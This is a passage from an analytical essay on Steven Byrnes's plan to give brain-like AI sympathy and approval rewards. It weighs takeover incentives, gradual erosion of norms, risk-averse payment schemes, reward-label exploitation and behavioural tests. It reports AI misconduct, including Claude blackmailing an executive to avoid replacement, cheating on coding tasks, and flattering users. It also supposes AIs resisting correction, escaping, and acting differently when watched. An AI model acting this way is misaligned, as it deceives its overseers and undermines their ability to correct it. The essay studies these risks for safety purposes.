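Suppose the same AI becomes powerful enough to produce 10,000 points of pleasure instead of 100. The threshold falls to about 0.005. The AI with w at 0.3 now gives forced pleasure a score of 2,965, though nobody has changed its settings. If its designers had capped the sympathy score at 10, the threshold would stay at about 0.92 however powerful the AI became.

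With the cap, saving a village and saving a continent might both score 10, in which case sympathy would give the AI no reason to prefer saving the continent. Designers could instead try to make disapproval grow with the AI's power. If the approval score for forced pleasure fell to −5,000 as the sympathy score rose to 10,000, the threshold would be about 0.33, close to where it started. But the AI would have to imagine a judge whose horror grew a hundredfold along with the pleasure, and human feelings don't usually grow in proportion like that.

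Byrnes gives a general argument that some workable balance exists. A strong enough sympathy reward would make the AI ruthlessly maximise bliss, and a weak enough one would have no effect, so there should be a range in between where the reward does something important without overriding everything else. He presents this as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, and the pessimist replies that the argument isn't conclusive.

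Adding a third plan to the toy example shows why. In this plan, the AI hides a problem to keep somebody happy. The plan scores 1 for sympathy, because the problem is still there, and 5 for approval, because nobody finds out. Its combined score is 5 − 4w, which beats honest help whenever w is below 0.2. At the original level of power, honest help wins when w is between 0.2 and 0.36. Once the AI can produce 10,000 points of pleasure, honest help never wins, because forced pleasure already outscores it at values of w far below 0.2. With the cap, honest help wins when w is between 0.2 and 0.92. A workable balance therefore may not exist for a powerful AI unless something limits how much it can gain from sympathy.

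The philosopher Joe Carlsmith advises against forbidding the worst acts outright in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. An AI with an absolute ban on lying couldn't lie even when a great deal depended on it, and it might become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it said would count as a lie. In the toy example, if forced pleasure scored minus infinity, so would every plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to it, and the AI could hardly consider anything but that risk. Carlsmith concludes that such restraints need a finite weight. It has to be high enough that the incentive to seek power doesn't override them, but not so high that the AI becomes too cautious to be useful.

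The toy example leaves out a lot. Programmers can set the weights on rewards, but the AI acts on desires it learns in training, and their weights may be quite different. The approval score also combines pride with the wish for future admiration, but the two could differ, since people on a pleasure drug might adore the AI that gave it to them.

The example also leaves out how the AI weighs one person against another. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a national-security AI that cared a lot about its own country and hardly at all about distant ones. The reader would prefer concern to fall off more gradually, for example with the square of distance instead of the fourth power. Someone ten times as far away would then count a hundredth as much, instead of the ten-thousandth that the fourth power would give.

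The most serious omission is that the approval scores are fixed, whereas a real AI could change what people approve of.

### Wearing down the norms

The AI with w at 0.3 rejects forced pleasure only because people hate the idea. At the original level of power, it would choose forced pleasure once the approval score rose from −50 to about −37, even though people would still disapprove. If their disapproval weakened by 2% a year, this would take 16 years.

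The AI could get there without breaking any norms. It might recommend sedatives to care-home residents who ask for them, then to residents who seem likely to want them, then to everyone whose family doesn't object. People at the time might find each step reasonable. The cap on sympathy would help too, because forced pleasure could win only if people's approval of it reached about +1.9.

Byrnes's pessimist raises this worry in the *Notes* and expects outcome desires to override conduct desires in the long run. An outcome desire aims at something definite, while a conduct desire such as respect for social norms is "squishy" and depends on opinions that the AI can influence. Carlsmith describes a more general version, the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. If designers make an AI unwilling to lie, it may look for a way to take over the world without lying, and test the limits of what counts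 as a lie. If the argument is right, it applies even to an AI with perfect human virtues.

The optimist replies that the pessimist assumes the AI's better side is stupid. An AI clever enough to steer a culture for decades should notice that this is bad and stop. The pessimist points out that human culture has drifted a long way with barely any forethought. The optimist answers that this happened because nobody was in charge, and that a single superintelligence could look ahead.

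The optimist is probably right that the AI would notice, but it is less clear why it would object. A pure conduct desire is only about the present act. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives the example of an agent that refuses to lie now even though it will predictably tell five lies later as a result. Such an agent could accept every small step towards sedating the population without objecting to where the steps lead. To object, it would also need an outcome desire about the future of the norms.

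The pessimist makes much the same complaint, accusing the optimist of having it both ways. The optimist answers that approval reward produces both kinds of desire. An AI might think of its life as a story, and take pride both in being kind today and in helping bring about a good future. The idea is attractive, but kindness today and a good future will sometimes conflict, and the optimist can't show that concern for the future would then be strong enough. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle but could well occur in practice.

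The outcome also depends on whether the AI imagines Hugh as he is today or a Hugh whose views change with the times. Today's Hugh would be appalled by a plan to make sedation normal within a generation, while the changing Hugh would object slightly less every year. Byrnes leans towards letting an AI's values go on developing, as people's do, and trusting it to use its foresight to preserve what matters to it. To strengthen that foresight, one reader suggested that the AI predict where a whole series of changes to itself would end before making any of them, and refuse if it ended in something like torture. The AI could make the same forecast for changes to a culture. As the reader said, this works only if the AI's values are decent to begin with.

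Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of moderate ability. He thinks the problem is worst when an AI has a huge number of ways to gain power, so people can reduce it by blocking some of them, for example by restricting which computers the AI can use. But it would be difficult to stop any AI that talks to millions of people from gaining power through public opinion.

### What decent people prove

The optimist also argues that humans have both rewards but mostly don't drug their friends or force anyone into an experience machine. The pessimist accepts this only in the short term, and suspects that over the long run human progress tends towards getting the pleasant feeling without serving its original purpose.

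Byrnes's whole approach relies on a broader argument that if humans can act in ways that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs can too, and if humans can't, we are doomed whatever we build. The first part depends on what "sufficiently human-like" includes. A decent person has the two rewards, but also ordinary intelligence, a single body and neighbours who can object. The second part is a reason to try his approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach will work.

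Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. He wrote that perhaps some people do make the world better, but only because of constraints such as limited intelligence. A designer couldn't rely on the same constraint in an AI, because somebody would copy the design and remove the limit. The toy example shows how he could be right. If a person and a superintelligence both have w at 0.3, but the person can produce only 100 points of pleasure and the superintelligence can produce 10,000, the person helps honestly and the superintelligence doesn't. Another reader thought the important constraint might be growing up with one body among others of similar ability, because even a person obsessed with making paperclips could do little alone and would have to win other people over.

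In 2017, Seth Herd co-wrote an optimistic paper on the safety of brain-like AI, but in the comments on his later essay *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, he says he no longer thinks being human-like is enough to make such an AI safe. He expects it probably won't have human social instincts, because they are so hard to reverse-engineer. He also argues that people behave well only within their particular social setting, which an AI wouldn't share even if it had those instincts.

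Herd adds that people often behave terribly within that setting too. He thinks psychopaths helped start atrocities such as genocide and slavery, but that many ordinary people joined in. Some convinced themselves that the victims had started it or weren't really human, which let them keep seeing themselves as good and avoid conflict with their peers. Others knew better but feared for their families. Those who deceived themselves are an awkward case for Byrnes, because they presumably had both rewards, and wanting to feel proud of themselves was part of why they took part. Someone replied that a language model has no peer group to pressure it. This reply is less reassuring about a brain-like AI that seeks approval, especially if it works alongside thousands of others.

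Byrnes accepts that the argument needs a lot of caveats. He points out that humans are currently working towards dangerous AI, and expects that new technology would eventually ruin us even without it. But he maintains the narrower claim that at least some people are making things better, and that AIs don't have to resemble the average person. To build AIs like those people, designers would need to know what makes them different, so Byrnes hopes to study how differences in the strength of innate drives produce different personalities.

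The narrower claim is reasonable, but it concerns people with human amounts of power. Byrnes says he wouldn't want to be benevolent dictator of the universe even if he could, because so much responsibility sounds terrifying. He may well mean it, but he has never actually faced that choice.

### Making the AI cautious instead

People may also refrain from taking over the world because they would probably fail and have something to lose. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill think such caution plausibly explains much of this restraint. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Such an AI would take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The reader who recommended this approach to Byrnes argued that it would keep an AI cooperative almost regardless of its goals.

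The proposal makes each extra dollar worth less to the AI than the last. In the main example, its satisfaction is:

utility = 1 − e^(−0.01 × wealth in dollars)

This can never exceed 1, and with $394 it is already about 0.98. If the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing, rebelling is worth 0.5. If it also thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it, a promise of $394 is worth 0.51 × about 0.98, or just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. Spread over time, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day. At the same odds, an AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than 98% of the universe.

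This works for much the same reason as the cap on sympathy, because enormous gains stop counting for much. Its advantage is that it could work even if the designers had given the AI the wrong goals. They wouldn't need to set the degree of risk aversion very precisely either. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for a superintelligent worker. But an AI that was much too risk-averse would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

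Payment fails when the AI is more confident of winning than of getting paid, because its utility can't exceed 1 and so no sum is large enough to make up the difference. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge this and aim the proposal mainly at earlier, less powerful AIs, which could admit to having bad goals or help with safety research.

Byrnes is concerned with AIs that may be past that stage. He doubted that payment could buy honest advice, and he argued that an AI afraid of a rival superintelligence could protect itself better by escaping than by talking to people. The reader answered that a risk-averse AI would rather be nearly certain of halving the danger than have an 80% chance of removing it. That is a good answer as long as escaping is risky. When Byrnes pressed his doubt about honest advice, the reader granted that he had "genuinely found a flaw", but thought it would matter only if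 rogue AIs were so hard to defend against that people wouldn't be safe even if friendly AIs handled the defense.

Byrnes then imagined an AI running 100 copies of itself on 100 servers, each with its own secret income, and asked why it would care about another $500. The reader replied that under this formula, an AI's attitude to risk doesn't depend on how rich it is. That's true, but it doesn't help if the AI can take what it wants without risk. The reader agreed that a superintelligence acting alone could probably do so, and proposed giving it control of its own account, so that payment would be as certain as victory. But people would then have nothing left to bargain with, and the AI might still decide that ruling the world was the safest way to protect its money. The reader maintained that developers could still apply the method cheaply to almost any type of AI.

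Designers can use risk aversion alongside the two rewards. *Risk-Averse AIs* presents it as an extra line of defence, and it might discourage an AI from attempting a takeover while its designers are still finding out whether they have the balance right. It would do much less to stop the AI from wearing down norms, because changing people's opinions a little every year carries hardly any risk.

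## Building the rewards and testing the result

Both rewards are hard to program because they depend on how somebody feels, and a computer has no ready-made signal for that. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes gives rough ideas for how to provide three things that a brain-like AI would need: labelled concepts of human feelings, a way to make it use those concepts when it thinks about people, and experiences that trigger the rewards.

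### Finding the AI's concept of happiness

A brain-like AI would learn its own concepts, which would at first be unlabelled patterns. One pattern might activate whenever somebody seemed happy, but the reward function couldn't use it until something had identified it. Byrnes considers three ways to identify such patterns.

The first option is to copy the brain. The AI would have human-like feelings of its own, and predictors would learn which of its concepts go with those feelings, as in the compassion/spite circuit. This would label the concepts automatically, but somebody has to build the feelings first. Byrnes says that no complete working model of human emotions and moods exists, and he doesn't know how to get one soon. A full wiring map of a human brain might be enough if people did a great deal of work to interpret it.

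The second way is to let the AI watch a huge amount of video. It would form concepts of emotions because they help to predict what people do next, and programmers would then find those concepts inside the AI and label them. Byrnes currently leans towards this. The third is to write the concepts by hand, which he suspects makes no sense. Listing the emotions is easy, but the AI also has to know how each one relates to a slammed door, a wedding or a one-word reply, and it can only get that knowledge by learning.

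The choice may also affect the AI's honesty. Byrnes isn't sure whether the desire-first route, in which pride in honesty grows out of a love of understanding, works in an AI without human-like feelings.

Researchers have already tried something like the second option on a language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern they call an emotion vector. To check that the vectors respond to meaning, they changed one number, the dose, in a message about taking a painkiller. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew more active and the "calm"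 vector less.

This is encouraging for the second option, because the model had formed concepts of feelings that researchers could find. But the vectors represent whichever emotion matters most to the text at that moment, not the feelings of one particular person over time. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read an executive's desperate emails, and again when it considered blackmailing him. If programmers connected sympathy reward to the "happy" vector alone, the AI could earn reward by writing a story about a happy character.

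The labels may also be slightly wrong. A pattern labelled "happy" could mean "somebody who says they are happy", and an AI rewarded for that could get people to say it without making them happy.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas Claude's representations of emotion are consistent and discrete. It adds that these representations change what Claude writes but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. The first option requires a working copy of human emotion, and these are good reasons not to treat the representations as one. The objections matter less for the second option, which only requires the AI to recognise feelings in other people.

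### Making the AI notice people

An AI could have an excellent concept of misery and never apply it to the person in front of it. The only plausible way Byrnes can think of to prevent this is to follow the brain fairly closely.

When an innate detector detects something, a reflex turns your eyes and attention towards it. If a spider crosses the wall while you are daydreaming about a holiday, the reflex interrupts the daydream, so you learn to associate the alarm with spiders and not with holidays. In Byrnes's account, the same reflex ensures that you are thinking about a person when your brain reads how they feel.

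He would also make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding, to counteract the AI's temptation to look away from suffering. In the invented units used earlier, thinking about a friend in agony brings −4, thinking about the friend after helping brings −0.8, and thinking about something else brings 0. A bonus of 5 for attending to the friend changes the first two to +1 and +4.2, so the AI would rather look than look away, and would rather help than just look. But it could still get +4.2 without helping, by persuading itself that the friend was coping. The bonus would also have to outweigh the worst suffering the AI might meet, and a bonus that large might make the AI never leave people alone.

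Programmers could build the detectors with ordinary machine learning, which can already recognise faces and speech. The detectors in human brains seem to respond to appealing animals, not just people. Byrnes's gut feeling is that an AI's detectors should respond only to people, and that the AI should treat animals well as far as people want it to. He thinks people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice. Anyone who thinks people should treat animals well even when it requires sacrifice will find this a weak safeguard.

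The AI's concern could still spread beyond what its detectors respond to. Byrnes would care about aliens who had no faces and communicated by gurgling, and an AI might likewise come to care about a chatbot with a pleasant voice.

The balance between the two rewards depends on when the circuit fires, so the detectors could also affect it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that many autistic people care less about admiration because they readily notice distant voices but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. If he is right, programmers could strengthen sympathy reward by making the AI more sensitive to bystanders, or approval reward by making it more sensitive to people who address it.

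### Video for sympathy, conversation for approval

Byrnes would train sympathy reward partly by having the AI watch lots of YouTube videos. The videos show people who are visibly happy or upset, and this reward requires nothing more. But the people on screen aren't thinking about the AI, so it can't learn from their reactions what people like or dislike about its own behaviour.

Some videos could even mislead the AI. A presenter who smiles into the camera seems to be making eye contact, and a simple detector would respond as though the smile were meant for the AI. But the presenter smiles regardless of what the AI has just done, so the AI would get approval reward at random and might learn only that presenters are pleasant to watch.

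For approval reward, the AI needs people who respond to it. Byrnes tentatively suggests plain conversation, in which someone asks the AI to solve a problem, it does so, and the person says "great!" Programmers would also need a substitute for eye contact. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem detects when someone turns to face us, even in sunglasses, just as a mouse needs to notice when a fox turns towards it. An AI on a server has no face to turn to, so its detector might respond to its name or a direct question.

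Saying "great!" is also much like the thumbs-up ratings that helped teach GPT-4o to flatter users, so the conversations alone would probably teach the AI to please people.

### Whose approval counts

Programmers could choose the AI's idols by using a video classifier to recognise particular people and having the AI respond to them with high arousal. This would give whoever chooses the idols a lot of power. The classifier would also need to be hard to fool, since anyone who could fake an idol's face and voice could teach the AI what to be proud of.

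One reader asked Byrnes whether an AI would value human approval at all. Birds have preferences about food, territory and mates, but we don't care whether they approve of our choices. An AI might see us the same way and care only what other AIs think. Byrnes replied that answering this would take a much more detailed plan, because programmers could adjust settings that no human or animal brain has.

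Based on his own model, a partial answer might be for programmers to set a minimum arousal for human beings. This would stop the AI from treating us like birds, but not from admiring something else more than us.

The desire-first route, which Byrnes prefers for producing honesty, gives programmers less control over whose approval counts, because the AI comes to admire whoever shares its enthusiasms. An AI that loves understanding things could well find its most exciting company in another AI that explains them faster and better than any human can. It might then take pride in being what that AI would admire. Programmers could build detectors that ignore AIs, but the learned part of the system might still come to treat anything that talks like a person as one.

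The reader also saw an advantage in approval reward, since the AI could change along with human values. Few people today would want an AI permanently loyal to the colonial values of the 1600s. But the reader pointed out that an AI built with approval reward could also follow a powerful group that had captured public opinion, or a majority that endorsed something evil.

### When to stop updating

The programmers also have to decide how long the labels should keep shaping what the AI wants. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" and discusses both sides in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*.

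If the labels keep shaping the AI's desires, it will learn to exploit their mistakes. Suppose the label "this person is pleased" is wrong in one situation in a thousand. This would hardly matter to an AI that met situations at random. But an AI that compares 10,000 plans will find about ten where the label is wrong, and if one of those gets the highest score, the AI will choose it. The reward then makes it want more plans like that one. Byrnes's extreme example is an AI that gets good feedback by kidnapping the families of the people who give the feedback. New technology adds to the problem by creating situations that nobody considered when making the labels.

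If the updating stops, the AI keeps learning about the world, and the concepts behind the labels change. Suppose it has learned to value helpfulness and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Talking this person out of their faith would be helpful in some senses and not in others. Byrnes thinks a human would consider the case from several angles and notice how each one felt, which means consulting their innate drives again. An AI that could no longer update might decide almost at random, or it might replace its old concept of helpfulness with better ones that had no labels and stop caring about being helpful.

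He thinks this second danger is easy to miss because a word like "flourishing" partly just means "good". When we ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, we use our whole moral sense to answer, and this makes the word seem to cover new cases easily.

A person can meet thousands of harmless garden spiders and stay afraid because the fear has stopped updating. The thought of a spider causes alarm, and the alarm then counts as evidence that the thought deserved it. Compassion for absent victims may last for a similar reason, but a mistaken reaction could last just as long. Byrnes has since become less hopeful about pausing updates. He now thinks that pausing them, by itself, produces phobias and caution, and that kindness depends on what the reward responds to.

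The AI might also make the decision itself. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI could likewise avoid any experience that would change its desires. This would preserve good desires, but it could also get in the way of programmers trying to correct bad ones. One commenter on *Perils* had the opposite worry, that an AI might happily get rid of the unpleasantness if it merely finds lying unpleasant. In the same way, you would happily wear a mask that filters the air if your walk to work went through a smelly passage.

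The result is also easier to predict if updating continues for long enough. The AI then ends up maximising its reward function, so people can at least study the function and ask what would score well. If updating stops early, the AI's desires depend on the order in which it learned things, and perhaps on the random numbers it started with. The same commenter pointed out that "over" and "under" suggest a happy medium, when an AI could easily have both problems at once.

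Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. He says he repeatedly rejected a plan because of one side of the dilemma, then rejected its replacement because of the other. He eventually decided that the dilemma has to be accepted, since it applies to human values too. If he has to choose, he would mostly keep updating, as people do. An AI that only thinks and gives advice could postpone part of the problem, because it would start work before the new technologies existed. But he thinks hard philosophical thinking could change its concepts just as drastically.

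### Five tests

Suppose somebody builds an AI with one or both rewards and puts it in charge of repairs in a block of flats. The five situations below should separate a considerate AI from a people-pleasing one. The predictions follow from Byrnes's theory, not from experiments. The third column describes an AI in which the wish for admiration is stronger than pride in acting well.

| Situation | Sympathy reward alone | Approval reward alone | Source of the test |
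|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can warm a tenant's cold flat, but she will think the weather has changed | Warms the flat | Paints the lobby, which everyone will notice | Adapted from the quiet-exit experiment |
| The chairman asks whether his scheme wasted money that nobody can get back, and it did | Tells him a comforting lie | Tells him what he wants to hear | Similar to published tests of flattery |
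| One tenant hides that she is freezing, and another pretends to be | Misses her if she seems fine; stops helping him once it sees through him | Leaves her alone; goes on helping him if that pleases him | Faked distress: published, with a simple agent. Hidden distress: inferred |
| Cheap paint would make factory workers abroad ill, and the tenants will never hear of it | Refuses, if it thinks about the workers | Buys the paint | Adapted from Byrnes's thought experiment about aliens |
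| The tenants want a lift, and the AI could talk them out of wanting one | Does whichever leaves them feeling better | Does whichever makes them like it more | Inferred |

An AI that warms the flat could be acting from sympathy or from pride. It might also suspect that someone reads its logs. Testers can't remove that suspicion, because someone has to read the logs to get a result, but they can vary how likely the AI thinks discovery is. If it warms the flat 95% of the time when it thinks discovery is likely and 60% when it thinks discovery is almost impossible, it was helping partly to be seen. A very capable AI might work out what the testers are comparing and help every time.

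The question about the chairman's scheme works only if the truth won't make anybody feel better. If his roof were leaking, sympathy would favour telling him, because he would be more miserable later if nobody did. An AI that tells him about the wasted money may still be pleasing the testers, if it has learned that they admire candour. The testers should therefore include some truths that they don't want to hear themselves, such as that their test is badly designed.

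The testers need to find out what the AI knows about the two tenants before they judge its motives. They could ask it to predict the temperature in every flat. If it knows that the quiet tenant is cold but does nothing to help her, the problem isn't poor perception. If it knows that the other tenant is warm and still sends an engineer, it probably wants his gratitude. The AI might also check on the quiet tenant only because frozen pipes are expensive, so the testers should repeat the test in a flat where the cold harms only her.

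Byrnes's thought experiment offers a series of worsening bargains, starting with preventing 100,000 HIV infections in exchange for a speck of dust in one alien's eye. Testers could vary the paint test in the same way, making the paint a little cheaper or the illness a little worse each time, and see where the AI refuses. An AI may refuse only because it is afraid of a scandal, but a considerate one should refuse at about the same point whether or not the workers could ever complain. An AI with only sympathy reward might refuse after seeing a photograph of one sick worker but not after reading that a thousand were sick.

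People might not do well on this test either. One commenter on *Perils* thought that at least 1–5% of people would keep accepting such bargains, and that much ordinary good behaviour comes from depending on others and the risk of getting caught. Byrnes agreed, since his argument needs only some people to be kinder than that.

In the last situation, either reward alone could lead the AI to change what the tenants want. If it seems to leave their wishes alone, that is some evidence of a conduct desire, such as pride in being honest with people. But it may be bad at persuasion, or so good that nobody notices. Testers could compare the tenants with people in a similar block over several years. Any difference might still come from honest information about the cost of lifts, so somebody the AI had never talked to would have to read what it told the tenants.

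### Looking for the motive inside

A capable AI could learn to recognise all five tests, and its explanations might not reveal why it acted as it did. Anthropic found that strengthening the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, with no sign of desperation.

The same technique could help testers. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of the test scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it, which showed that these patterns affected the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also influence how much the model flatters. In a brain-like AI, testers might suppress the pattern for "this person is pleased with me", without changing the one for "this person is all right",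 and see whether the AI still warmed the flat. They would first have to find two separate patterns, which is harder than finding a general one for happiness.

They should also use labels that have never affected the AI's reward, because the AI may already have learned to exploit the ones that have. If programmers then trained the AI until the test readings looked good, they would spoil those labels too. Anthropic similarly warns that training models not to express emotion may teach them to hide what is going on inside without changing it.
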